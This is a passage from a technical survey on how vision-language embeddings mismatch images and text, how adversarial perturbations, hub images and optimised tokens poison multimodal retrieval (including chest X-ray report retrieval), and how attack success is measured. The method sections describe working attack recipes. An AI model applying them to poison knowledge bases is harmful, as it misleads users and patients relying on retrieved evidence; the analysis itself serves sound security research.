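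CLIP can score a mismatched image and text as high as a matching pair, or higher. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows six pairs of captions, chosen as illustrations rather than sampled, and CLIP scored the incorrect caption higher in five. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared CLIP's scores for sentences paired with the right image and with a similar wrong one, and the two distributions largely overlapped. Food words shared by the sentence and both images raised the right image's score by 0.042 and the wrong image's by 0.050.

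A small difference in similarity can still be useful if the correct text scores higher. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes how CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, diagnoses by comparing the image's similarity to a positive prompt with its similarity to a negative one. This cancels much of what the two prompts share. With the scores in the table, this method would compare 0.29 with 0.28 and correctly conclude that there is a chair. A retriever never makes this comparison between a caption and its negation.

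### Training on hard negatives

One remedy is to add the missing hard negatives, which are similar but incorrect captions and images, to the training batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave each caption a false copy with two nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped, added similar images, and fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO. Accuracy on relations rose from 59% to 81%. Fine-tuning on MSCOCO without these hard negatives reached only 63%, so they account for most of the gain.

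The improvement did not extend to negation. On NegBench's MSCOCO questions, their model, NegCLIP, scored 28.6%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary CLIP.

Training on negation can also teach a model a shortcut. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) reports accuracy above 99% for its CoN-CLIP model on test captions containing "not". Those captions followed a template, and the model did no better than CLIP overall on NegBench's more varied sentences. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP moved negated captions about different objects towards a single point, so "no chair" and "no teapot" became hard to tell apart. They instead had a language model write varied negated captions for about 10 million images, and added training on multiple-choice questions with four options.

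| Training | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues: swapped words | Relations, 59% to 81% | Labelling ImageNet photographs, 75% to 72% |
| Alhamoud and colleagues: varied negation and questions | NegBench questions, 39.2% to 54.4% | Right photograph in the top five, 54.2% instead of 58.8% with the original captions |
| Erez and colleagues: X-ray captions that agree or conflict | "A and no B" queries, 20.0% to 42.0% | Single-finding queries, 50.0% to 48.0% |
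| Vu and Sheshappanavar: opposite X-ray prompts | Negated prompts, up by nearly 15% | A slight drop on positive prompts |

These drawbacks look small, but most benchmarks miss another one. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested fine-tuned models on captions that had been reworded without changing their meaning. The models had become oversensitive and marked down correct rewordings too. In a knowledge base, that would push honest entries with unexpected wording down the ranking.

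The choice of loss also matters, because a standard contrastive loss treats a picture with one wrong colour as no better than a picture of something else. When Song and colleagues trained the 2B Qwen3-VL-Embedding model with this loss on their own hard negatives, its average over three benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 55.3%. They then had a reranker score five candidate images for each query, from a full match to an unrelated scene, and trained the embedding model to reproduce the relative scores. The average rose to 64.1%.

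Kang and colleagues argue that retraining cannot fully solve the problem as long as the score is the cosine between one image vector and one text vector. They first require an image of two objects to be close to the descriptions of both and far from everything else. The best position for the image is then the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1. A sum doesn't depend on order, so if the colours' vectors are simply added too, a green seat by a white wall gets the same vector as a white seat by a green wall. They make similar arguments for spatial relations and negation.

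Kang and colleagues' proof applies to a space that meets every condition they set, and some of those conditions are demanding. For instance, a picture of a chair must be less similar to "no chair" than to any other text, including one about a teapot. The proof also uses the best position for each image, but a working retriever only has to rank the right caption first, and many positions allow that. The gains from hard negatives, all measured with cosine scores, show that retrievers can improve without reaching that ideal. Their alternative compares every patch of the image with every word fragment of the text, then uses a small neural network to score the resulting grid. An operator who adopted it would have to store many vectors for each image instead of one.

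## How optimisation brings a contradictory image and text together

In the example of the Alder chair, a slight change to the attacker's photograph raised its cosine with the question from 0.72 to 0.82. An attacker can compute such a change with the same tools that train an encoder, adjusting the image's pixels instead of the encoder's parameters. The attack can bring the embeddings of an image and a text close together even when the two have nothing in common, because it does not rely on a false caption sharing words with a true one.

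### Moving an image towards a text

Let $I$ be the original image, $\delta$ the change to its pixels, and $t$ the text that the attacker wants the image to match. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f_I(I+\delta),\,f_T(t)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value change by up to 16 levels, about 6% of the range.

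The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cosine for the image as it now stands.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the cosine.
3. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.

With $\eta$ for the size of the step and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the projection, one round is

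$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\cos(f_I(I+\delta),f_T(t))\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 3. If more red keeps raising the cosine, the value goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. Many papers call the method projected gradient descent because they minimise 1 minus the cosine, which is equivalent to maximising the cosine.

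If $t$ is the entry's own caption, the attack raises within-pair similarity, which helps the entry pass a consistency filter. If $t$ is a question that users are likely to ask, the attack raises query-entry similarity and the entry's rank. One image can do both. If the embeddings of the question and the caption have a cosine similarity of $c$, a vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each, which is 0.95 for $c=0.8$. The CMCI attack of Zuo and colleagues adds another term to the objective, for the probability of a chosen wrong answer.

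### Why small changes are enough

An image gives the attacker a great many values to adjust. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, it has 150,528 colour values. Write $g_i$ for the rate at which the cosine changes with value $i$. For a small perturbation,

$$\Delta\cos\ \approx\ \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i\ \le\ \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The attacker reaches the upper limit by moving every value the full distance in its most useful direction, so the tiny effects add up. In random noise of the same size, most of these effects cancel out. If all the rates have the same magnitude, the typical effect of the noise is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. An encoder can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a computed perturbation that is no larger.

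Training also leaves plenty of room in the embedding space for the attack. Because of the modality gap, genuine pairs can end up with modest cosine similarities, and nothing in the loss ensures that only matching images can lie closer to a text than that.

### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues described "illusions" in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. An illusion is an image or sound that has been altered so that it seems almost unchanged to a person, but its vector lies close to the vector of a different kind of input chosen by the attacker.

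Their main targets were ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of input, and AudioCLIP, which handles text, images and sound. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and matched them at random with labels from the same set, worded as "A photo of a ...", so most of the pairs were contradictory. The attack succeeded if the encoder placed the altered photograph closer to the false label than to any other label.

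| Pair | Budget | ImageBind cosine | ImageBind success | AudioCLIP cosine | AudioCLIP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its true label | No change | 0.29 | – | 0.14 | – |
| Photograph and a false label | No change | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Photograph and a false label | 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Photograph and a false label | 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Photograph and a false label | 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

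Changing each colour value by a single level made the false pairs, on average, about twice as close as the true ones. ImageBind's score rose from 0.09 to 0.57, which for a 224-by-224 image is about three millionths per colour value. A cosine of 0.96 is far above anything genuine pairs reach and could in principle give the attacker away, so a careful attacker would stop at an ordinary score.

Any model that takes its input from the encoder inherits the error. A classifier gave the attacker's label to 64% of the pictures that an image generator drew from the altered photographs' vectors. It gave the correct label to only 42% of the pictures drawn from the unaltered photographs' vectors. But the error is specific to the encoder. When the same classifier was shown the altered photographs directly, it still gave 77% of them the original label, compared with 85% before the attack.

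Ordinary image processing also weakens the effect unless the attacker plans for it. Saving the altered images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, cut the success rate to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG compression in the optimisation, success after compression rose to 88% and 94%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that redrawing the image with a generative model brings success on ImageBind close to zero.

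An attacker who cannot compute gradients can try random changes and keep those that improve the score. This fooled ImageBind for 98% of the images, with an average of about 19,000 queries per image. It worked for 30% of the images on Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service. Starting from images already optimised on open encoders raised the success rate on Titan to 42%, for roughly a dollar per image.

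The Titan result may not carry over to retrieval, where the altered images would have to outscore genuine matches. The average cosine similarity between the altered images and their false labels was 0.42, below the 0.47 for true pairs, partly because the search stopped once the false label scored highest.

### One image for thousands of queries

An illusion targets one text, but *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes single images made to rank highly for thousands of unrelated queries. Such an image is a hub, an item that lies unusually close to many others. Hubs also occur naturally in high-dimensional spaces and are a known nuisance in search.

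To make one deliberately, the attacker collects some sample queries, averages their vectors, and moves an image towards the average by projected gradient ascent. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the query vectors, scaled to length 1, and $m$ their mean. The average cosine between the queries and $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{u_i\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\lVert m\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j}$$

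The average cosine between the queries and their centre is the square root of the average cosine between the queries themselves. In ImageBind, a random text has an average cosine of 0.219 with other texts, which predicts about 0.47 for the centre. The measured value was 0.454. Photographs had an average cosine of only 0.311 with their own captions, so an image at the centre of the texts would usually be closer to a query than the right photograph is. The optimised images did not quite reach the centre, but their average cosine with the queries was 0.392, still above the photographs' 0.311.

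The main test used 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and 25,000 captions as queries. A hub made using only 100 of those captions, with a budget of 16/255, ranked first for 85.1% of all queries on average. This was more than 21,000 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The right photograph came first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%, but its presence in the top five fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%, because a hub takes up one place. A system that passes five entries to the generator would usually still include the genuine evidence, along with an irrelevant image.

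A hub that appears for every search is also easy to notice. Zhang, Suya and colleagues therefore made narrower hubs, each aimed at a cluster of queries with related meanings. These came first for all the targeted queries and for 8.6% of the full set. Hubs aimed at all queries containing a particular word came first for only 28.6% of those queries, probably because captions that share a word can be about quite different things.

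The attacker needs to know roughly what users ask. When the sample queries were captions of video clips, a general hub ranked first for 35.8% of the MSCOCO queries. When the sample queries were about birds, the share fell to 4.8%.

Hubs were less effective in searches that compare images with images. On a set of bird photographs, an ImageBind hub reached the top ten for 87.7% of queries but came first for only 5.5%. Zhang, Suya and colleagues suggest that the modality gap is the reason, since a hub here has to outscore genuine matches between two images, which score much higher than genuine matches between an image and a text.

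### Pushing true pairs apart

Other attacks are designed mainly to separate an image from its true text, rather than to match it with a particular false one. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, introduced one such attack, C-PGC. It trains a network to produce one pixel pattern to add to every image, along with one word to substitute into every caption.

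The training loss is a contrastive loss that reverses the roles of matching and non-matching captions. It falls as an altered image becomes less similar to its own captions and more similar to the captions in a random sample that lie farthest from the original image. On photographs from the Flickr30K dataset, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, CLIP failed to retrieve the right caption for 88.9% of the images it had previously matched correctly.

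C-PGC largely failed with a perturbation of 4/255, whereas illusions needed only 1/255. An illusion's perturbation is made for one image, but a C-PGC pattern has to work on every image, including those the attacker has never seen.

Pushing pairs apart is of little use to an attacker who plants entries in a knowledge base. A consistency filter can more easily reject an entry whose image and text lie far apart, and an entry far from the users' queries never reaches the generator. Pushing pairs apart could keep genuine entries from being retrieved, but only if the attacker can alter those entries or the queries.

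### An X-ray matched to the wrong reports

In *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker alters the query and leaves the knowledge base untouched. A user submits a chest X-ray, the retriever finds the closest written reports, and a vision-language model writes a new report from the X-ray and the retrieved text. The false pair consists of one patient's X-ray and reports about a disease the patient doesn't have. Shang and colleagues give insurance fraud as a motive, since someone could use the output to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis.

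Write $s_+$ for the similarity between the altered X-ray and its true report, and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for its similarities to a set of wrong reports. The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{k}e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k/\tau}+e^{s_+/\tau}}$$

This loss falls as the X-ray moves closer to the wrong reports or further from the true one. Because the wrong reports enter the loss as a sum, one very close report can bring it near zero, so the X-ray doesn't have to be close to all of them.

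The attacker can't see the target's encoder, so they optimise the X-ray on substitute models. The test used 100 X-rays that the system had classified as normal. The knowledge base held 1,000 reports of pneumonia and 1,000 normal ones. An attack counted as successful if DeepSeek, a language model used as a judge, found pneumonia in the generated report. DeepSeek's verdicts matched those of medically trained annotators on 96.6% of a separate sample of 500 reports.

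The table shows results with LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, as the generator. The "push only" column shows results for an older method that Shang and colleagues adapted to move each X-ray away from its true report.

| Retriever | Push only, 8/255 | Medusa, 2/255 | Medusa, 8/255 | Medusa, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MONET | 2% | 14% | 63% | 87% |
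| BiomedCLIP | 31% | 48% | 66% | 93% |

Almost any attack worked on PMC-CLIP at any budget, so those results are evidence that the retriever is weak, not that Medusa is strong. Medusa made a large difference on MONET and BiomedCLIP. The retrieval results follow the same pattern. Larger budgets brought more pneumonia reports into the top five with MONET and BiomedCLIP, while PMC-CLIP returned nearly the maximum number even at 2/255.

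*Medusa* reports a headline average success rate above 90%. Averaged over the three retrievers, the attack reached that level only for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at a budget of 32/255, where the mean was 93%. At the same budget, the means for the general-purpose generator LLaVA and for a second disease, edema, were 82% to 83%. A budget of 32/255 allows changes of an eighth of the brightness range, which a radiologist might well notice. At 8/255, the mean for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med was 76%.

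The task also makes the attack easier. Half of the knowledge base described pneumonia, so matching the X-ray to any of 1,000 entries would count as success, and almost any consistent error away from "normal" would lead to one of them.

### Changing the text instead

Text cannot be changed in small steps the way a pixel's colour can, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "green" to "white". The gradient may point towards a useful change that no actual word matches, so the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens, the words or pieces of words that text encoders read. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five.

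Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that deciding whether some short prefix can lift a text above a given similarity is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem, even for a very simple encoder that adds up its tokens' vectors. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target, and no known method solves every case quickly.

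An attacker doesn't need the exact optimum, though. Chang and colleagues sample many token sequences, keep the ones that score best, and draw the next samples from a distribution shifted towards them. The method needs only the vectors that the embedding model returns. Most of their tests are on text, but one uses 20 MSCOCO photographs as queries and 25,000 captions as the store. In that test, they add a few optimised tokens to a fixed malicious text and record how often searching with a photograph returns it.

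| Added tokens | Malicious text ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on only 20 photographs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%, but the result is still strong for so few tokens. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the low similarity between photographs and their correct captions, the same weakness that illusions and hubs exploit. A false caption that already names most of what the picture shows would start out more similar to the picture than their malicious text did, and would probably need less optimisation.

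Text is harder to optimise, but not necessarily more expensive. In the text-only tests, the search made up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model for each target query, which cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The greater drawback for the attacker is that anyone who reads the caption can see the added words, whereas a small pixel change may go unnoticed even when someone looks carefully.

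### When closeness survives on another encoder

An attacker who can download the target's encoder can optimise the image and text on it directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to bring them close together on a different encoder, and the attack depends on their also being close on the target's. Results in this second case range from complete success to none.

| Attack and its goal | Optimised on | Tested on | Success |
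|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion: false label is closest | OpenCLIP, transformer version | ImageBind | 100% |
| Illusion: false label is closest | OpenCLIP, transformer version | OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 0% |
| Illusion: false label is closest | Both OpenCLIP versions | AudioCLIP, partly trained | 90% |
| Hub: ranks first for a query | ImageBind, AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP ResNet | OpenCLIP, transformer version | 76.2% |
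| Hub: ranks first for a query | ImageBind and both OpenCLIP versions | AudioCLIP, partly trained | 0.2% |
| C-PGC: right caption loses first place | CLIP, transformer version | CLIP, ResNet version | 66.1% |

A shared image encoder is the best predictor of whether illusions and hubs transfer between models. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, comes in two neural network designs, transformer and ResNet. ImageBind builds on CLIP's transformer version, so the 100% in the first row comes close to attacking the same model twice. AudioCLIP builds on the ResNet version. Illusions worked on a checkpoint from partway through AudioCLIP's training but failed on the finished model, apparently because further training on new data had moved its vectors too far.

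Optimising a perturbation on several encoders at once helps it transfer if one of them is related to the target. Zhang, Jha and colleagues achieved transfer across the two designs this way, but their substitute encoders included a relative of each unseen target, so the result does not show that a perturbation can transfer to an unrelated encoder.

Optimising on a relative of the target model is not always enough either. The hubs tested on AudioCLIP were made using a group of models that included its relative, the OpenCLIP ResNet, but they ranked first for only 0.2% of queries. Some closeness did carry over, as their median rank was about 600 out of 5,001, compared with about 2,500 for a random image. But a hub has to outscore the best genuine photograph for many queries, while an illusion only has to pick out one label.

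Attacks that only separate an image from its true caption transfer between models more easily than attacks that match it to a chosen text. A C-PGC pattern optimised on the transformer version of CLIP also broke 66.1% of the matches on the ResNet version, where illusions scored zero. The tests are not strictly comparable, since C-PGC also changes a word in each caption. A difference is still to be expected, because an image can move away from its true caption in a great many directions, but very few of them lead to a chosen text.

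Medusa's goal was also fairly broad, which may help to explain its 63% success rate on MONET. According to the paper, MONET uses a ResNet image encoder and none of the substitutes do. Shang and colleagues also penalise perturbations whose gradients differ between the substitutes, and they include the general-purpose CLIP among the substitutes. Without either measure, success on MONET was 51%. They describe the substitutes as completely different in architecture from the retrievers, but their appendix lists the same image-encoder design for three of the four substitutes and for PMC-CLIP, the easiest target.

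The attacks worked less well on commercial systems. Only 3% of illusions made on open encoders worked on Titan without further queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues attacked an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses its own variant of CLIP. Hubs made on OpenCLIP reached the top five results for 31.7% of queries. A random image would do so for about 2.5%, because the store held only 200 genuine images.

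Optimised text transfers just as unevenly. In the text-only tests by Chang and colleagues, token sequences made on one of Alibaba's Qwen embedding models generally worked on the others. Those made on the smallest Qwen model reached the top five for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model, but sequences made on OpenAI's model reached the top five for an average of 74% of queries across the eight models tested. Nobody has explained this asymmetry. None of these studies tried to transfer an altered image to the newer embedding models built on multimodal language models, such as Gemini Embedding 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

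## How the attacks are measured

The success rates of illusions and hubs are not comparable because the two attacks have different goals. Tests of whole question-answering systems add more goals, since an attacker may aim at what the system retrieves or at what it answers. An "attack success rate" is therefore informative only if the study names the goal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a paper on attempts to get harmful answers from language models, cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge success.

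### The basic measures

Suppose a test asks $d$ questions. For question $i$, let $C_i$ be the genuine entries that contain the answer, $P_i$ the poisoned entries aimed at the question, and $R_i$ the entries that reach the generator after any reranking. Ha and colleagues measure recall, the share of the relevant entries that the search finds, for each kind:

$$\text{true-entry recall}=\frac{\sum_i\lvert R_i\cap C_i\rvert}{\sum_i\lvert C_i\rvert}\qquad\text{poisoned-entry recall}=\frac{\sum_i\lvert R_i\cap P_i\rvert}{\sum_i\lvert P_i\rvert}$$

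They also compare the system's answer $\hat a_i$ with the correct answer $a_i$ and the attacker's answer $b_i$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i\sim a_i]\qquad\text{attacker's-answer rate}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i\sim b_i]$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that two answers match under the test's scoring rule, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two rates may not add up to 100%, since the system may refuse to answer or make another kind of mistake.

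Another set of measures follows the attack through the stages. Let $n_R$ be the number of questions for which at least one poisoned entry reaches the generator, and $n_{RA}$ the number of those that also get the attacker's answer. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{n_{RA}}{d}}_{\text{end-to-end success}}=\underbrace{\frac{n_R}{d}}_{\text{retrieval success}}\times\underbrace{\frac{n_{RA}}{n_R}}_{\text{generation success given retrieval}}$$

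Retrieval success equals poisoned-entry recall if the attacker plants one entry per question. In one of Ha and colleagues' attacks, the attacker plants five entries and uses them for every question. If the generator receives only one entry, recall cannot exceed 20%, even when retrieval success is 100%.

Liang and colleagues measure the generation stage differently, by giving the generator the poisoned image for every question, whether or not the retriever would have found it. The result could differ from $n_{RA}/n_R$ if the questions that retrieve poisoned images are unusually easy or hard to corrupt, but it made little difference in their tests. With 30,000 COCO photographs in the store, the best image retriever found 84.1% of the poisoned images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of them when it received them directly. Multiplying these rates gives 58.4%, close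 to the highest end-to-end rate they measured with that store and generator, 59.0%.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker plants one entry for each of 1,000 questions, and the generator receives one entry per question.

| | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Other answer or refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entry retrieved | 525 | 90 | 135 | 750 |
| Poisoned entry not retrieved | 10 | 200 | 40 | 250 |
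| All questions | 535 | 290 | 175 | 1,000 |

Retrieval success is 750/1,000, or 75%. Generation success given retrieval is 525/750, or 70%. End-to-end success is 525/1,000, or 52.5%. A paper could truthfully report any of these as its attack success rate. The first measures the attack's effect on the search, the second measures its effect on the generator, and the third measures what users experience.

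Poisoned-entry recall is also 75%. If each question has one genuine entry, true-entry recall can be at most 25%. Accuracy is 29%. If the system answered 80% of questions correctly before the attack, the attack lowered its accuracy by 51 percentage points.

The attacker's-answer rate is 53.5%, slightly above end-to-end success, because it includes ten questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer without seeing the poisoned entry. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, the attacker tries to maximise this rate. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only poisoning, excludes questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer before the attack. If 20 of the 535 were such questions, this rule would give 51.5%.

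### What the model knew beforehand

A false entry may fill a gap in the generator's knowledge or override something it knew. Liang and colleagues distinguish these cases by first asking the generator each question without retrieval. They then compute three rates:

- **Poison Override Rate:** among questions it had answered correctly, the share for which the poisoned image produces the attacker's answer.
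- **Poison Induction Rate:** among questions it had not answered correctly, the share for which the poisoned image produces the attacker's answer.
- **Clean Help Rate:** among those same missed questions, the share for which the genuine image produces the correct answer.

In the example, suppose the generator could answer 400 of the 750 questions without retrieval. With the poisoned entry, it gives the attacker's answer to 240 of those 400, an override rate of 60%, and to 285 of the other 350, an induction rate of 81%. If genuine images would have led it to the right answer for 245 of those 350, the Clean Help Rate is 70%.

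Generation success is the average of the override and induction rates, weighted by how many questions the generator can and can't answer without retrieval. It would be 62% if the generator knew 90% of the answers and 79% if it knew 10%, even if the generator responded to poisoned evidence in the same way. The choice of questions can therefore change the result. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that both of their generators missed without retrieval, which left 125 of 229 on one dataset and 1,261 of 2,511 on the other. Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of questions that two screening models both answered correctly and questions that both missed.

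A correct answer without retrieval is only a rough sign that the generator knows the answer. On yes-or-no questions, a generator that guesses will be right half the time, and the override rate counts those correct guesses as knowledge.

### Allowing for guesses

Yang and colleagues correct accuracy for guessing. If $s$ is the raw accuracy and $s_0$ the accuracy expected from random guesses, the corrected score is

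$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}\right)$$

Accuracy is corrected for guessing, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. This makes true-or-false and four-option questions easier to compare, but the scores look lower than ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o's scores of 67.4% without retrieval and 89.6% with an untampered store correspond to about 83.7% and 94.8% accuracy on true-or-false questions.

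Because negative scores are set to zero, an attack that made the system wrong on every true-or-false question would give a score of 0, the same as random guessing. Several of the scores under attack are exactly 0, so they could reflect either guessing or consistently wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also report a "filtered" score, the corrected accuracy on only the questions for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry. This separates the effect of the false report from the difficulty of getting it retrieved. But the filtered questions may differ from the rest. Under a rival attack used for comparison, GPT-5 scored 97.8% on the filtered true-or-false questions from one X-ray dataset, compared with 93.9% on the full set with a clean store. The poisoned entries are unlikely to have improved its answers, so the filtered questions were probably easier. A fair comparison would use the same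 questions with the clean store.

### Controls

A fall in accuracy does not show what caused it. The false caption may have misled the generator, or the planted entry may simply have displaced the genuine one. Five control runs can separate the explanations:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | What the generator knows or guesses |
| Clean store | Normal accuracy, and how often the attacker's answer appears anyway |
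| True image, false caption | The effect of the text |
| False image, true caption | The effect of the image |
| Unrelated entry | The effect of losing the genuine evidence |

For the last three, the experimenter should also hand the entry directly to the generator. Otherwise a weak result may only mean that the retriever did not retrieve it.

In one comparison, Ha and colleagues paired false captions with blank images. The system never retrieved these entries, yet its answers matched the attacker's for 4.8% of questions when the generator received one entry without reranking. The rate was the same when the false captions accompanied the true photographs, although the system retrieved those entries for 43.2% of questions. The false captions therefore had no measurable effect beyond the background rate. The comparison also included noisy photographs and unrelated ones, but all twelve published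 figures are identical across these two conditions, which suggests a copying error.

Yang and colleagues used the altered X-ray with the original report in one run, and the unaltered X-ray with the false report in another. Accuracy recovered in both runs. The first run is closer to the "unrelated entry" control than to "false image, true caption", because the retrieved X-ray and report are accurate but belong to a different patient.

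### The store, the sample and the encoder

A small store can make poisoned documents seem easier to retrieve than they are. For one dataset, Lu and colleagues indexed 100 poisoned documents with only 115 to 127 genuine passages from a collection of 2.68 million, so nearly half of the store was poisoned. They also counted retrieving any poisoned document as a success, even one written for another question. All five attacks then had a retrieval success of 100%, which is almost no evidence of how effective they are. Lu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and ran a separate test with up to 100,000 genuine documents from another dataset.

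A small poisoned share can make an attack look weaker than it is. *Poisoned-MRAG* describes planting five image-text pairs per question in a store of 481,782. That is only about 0.001% of the store, but five entries are enough to fill a top-five list of results. A study should report both the poisoned share of the whole store and the number of poisoned entries per question.

The store's contents matter as much as its size. Liang and colleagues tested stores of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. As they describe the set-up, a doctored picture of a particular bird or building competes with these general photographs, not with the original picture they altered. A store that held the original would be a harder test.

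Figures can also be combined only if they are based on the same number of retrieved entries. On one set of chest X-rays, Yang and colleagues reported retrieval success of 32.6% for first place and 75.9% for the top five. Their main answer tests gave the generator only one entry, so the 75.9% does not apply to those tests. With more entries, the generator may receive genuine evidence alongside the false.

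Finally, a study should test the attack on an encoder that wasn't used to optimise it, preferably one unrelated to those that were. It should also vary the questions, because real users won't repeat the attacker's wording. Ha and colleagues did this by having a language model paraphrase each question.

Small samples add uncertainty to all these rates. With 125 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Lu and colleagues report 88% success in their main test on one dataset but 71% in a later test with apparently the same generator, retriever and settings. This 17-point difference is larger than their attack's lead of 0 to 11 points over its strongest rival. They ran each test once and warn that the separate runs may have used different questions.

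### Deciding whether an answer matches

Ha and colleagues use exact match on one dataset, counting an answer as a match only if it is identical to the reference. This is easy to compute and repeatable, but it can miss "the seat is white" when the reference is "white". On their other dataset, they check for overlap in key entities, which allows more varied wording but can count "green, not white" as a match for the attacker's answer, "white", even though the response rejects it.

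A language model can judge meaning instead. Lu and colleagues instruct their judge to count a success only if the answer presents the false claim as fact, so a refusal or a correction counts as a failure. The difficulty is that the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how they change the reported rate. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then on average

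$$\text{reported rate}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks ($t$) and 16% of failed attacks ($f$) as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks much less secure only because the judge makes different errors on its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and each attack.

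Lu and colleagues published enough detail to apply the formula. On 100 answers from one dataset, the judge counted 78 successes, compared with 75 by majority vote of three human annotators. However, the judge accepted 5 of the 25 answers that the annotators considered failures. If a defence cut the true success rate to 10% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reported rate would be about 28%, making the defence look far weaker than it was. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 25 failures.

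Summary figures hide such errors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 for those same 100 answers. For Liang and colleagues' judge, it was about 0.9 when comparing answers and 0.73 when deciding whether an edited image supported the false answer. Yang and colleagues used three models to judge generated X-ray reports and found a correlation of 0.85 with two medically trained annotators on 100 reports. A judge that was consistently too lenient could still have a high correlation.

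The model that scores the answers may also have helped to create the attack. Liang and colleagues used one model, Gemma 4 31B, to choose the false answers, plan the image edits, discard failed edits and score the final answers. They argue that this keeps the criterion constant, but it also means that any errors the model tends to miss can affect every step.

The published success rates exclude failed edits, covering only the 4,416 of 6,046 attempts that passed the check. This is reasonable for estimating the danger of a finished image, since an attacker could run the same check before planting anything, but it overstates how often an attempt works. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 73.9% of the images that passed and 60.0% of all the images.

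### Testing stealth with people

Researchers often call their poisoned entries stealthy, but few have asked people to look for them. Lu and colleagues list the stealth evaluation as "not reported" for all five attacks they compare. Liang and colleagues checked their images with a forgery detector and the generated captions with automated text filters. Limiting pixel changes doesn't ensure that people will miss them, because changes within the same limit may be invisible on a busy photograph and obvious on the dark, even background of an X-ray.

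Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned reports in a pool of 200, of which 2, 5, 10 or 20 were poisoned. Their average F1, which combines the share of flagged reports that were poisoned with the share of poisoned reports that they flagged, fell from 0.49 with 20 poisoned reports to 0.09 with two. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are subtle, especially when poisoned reports are rare.

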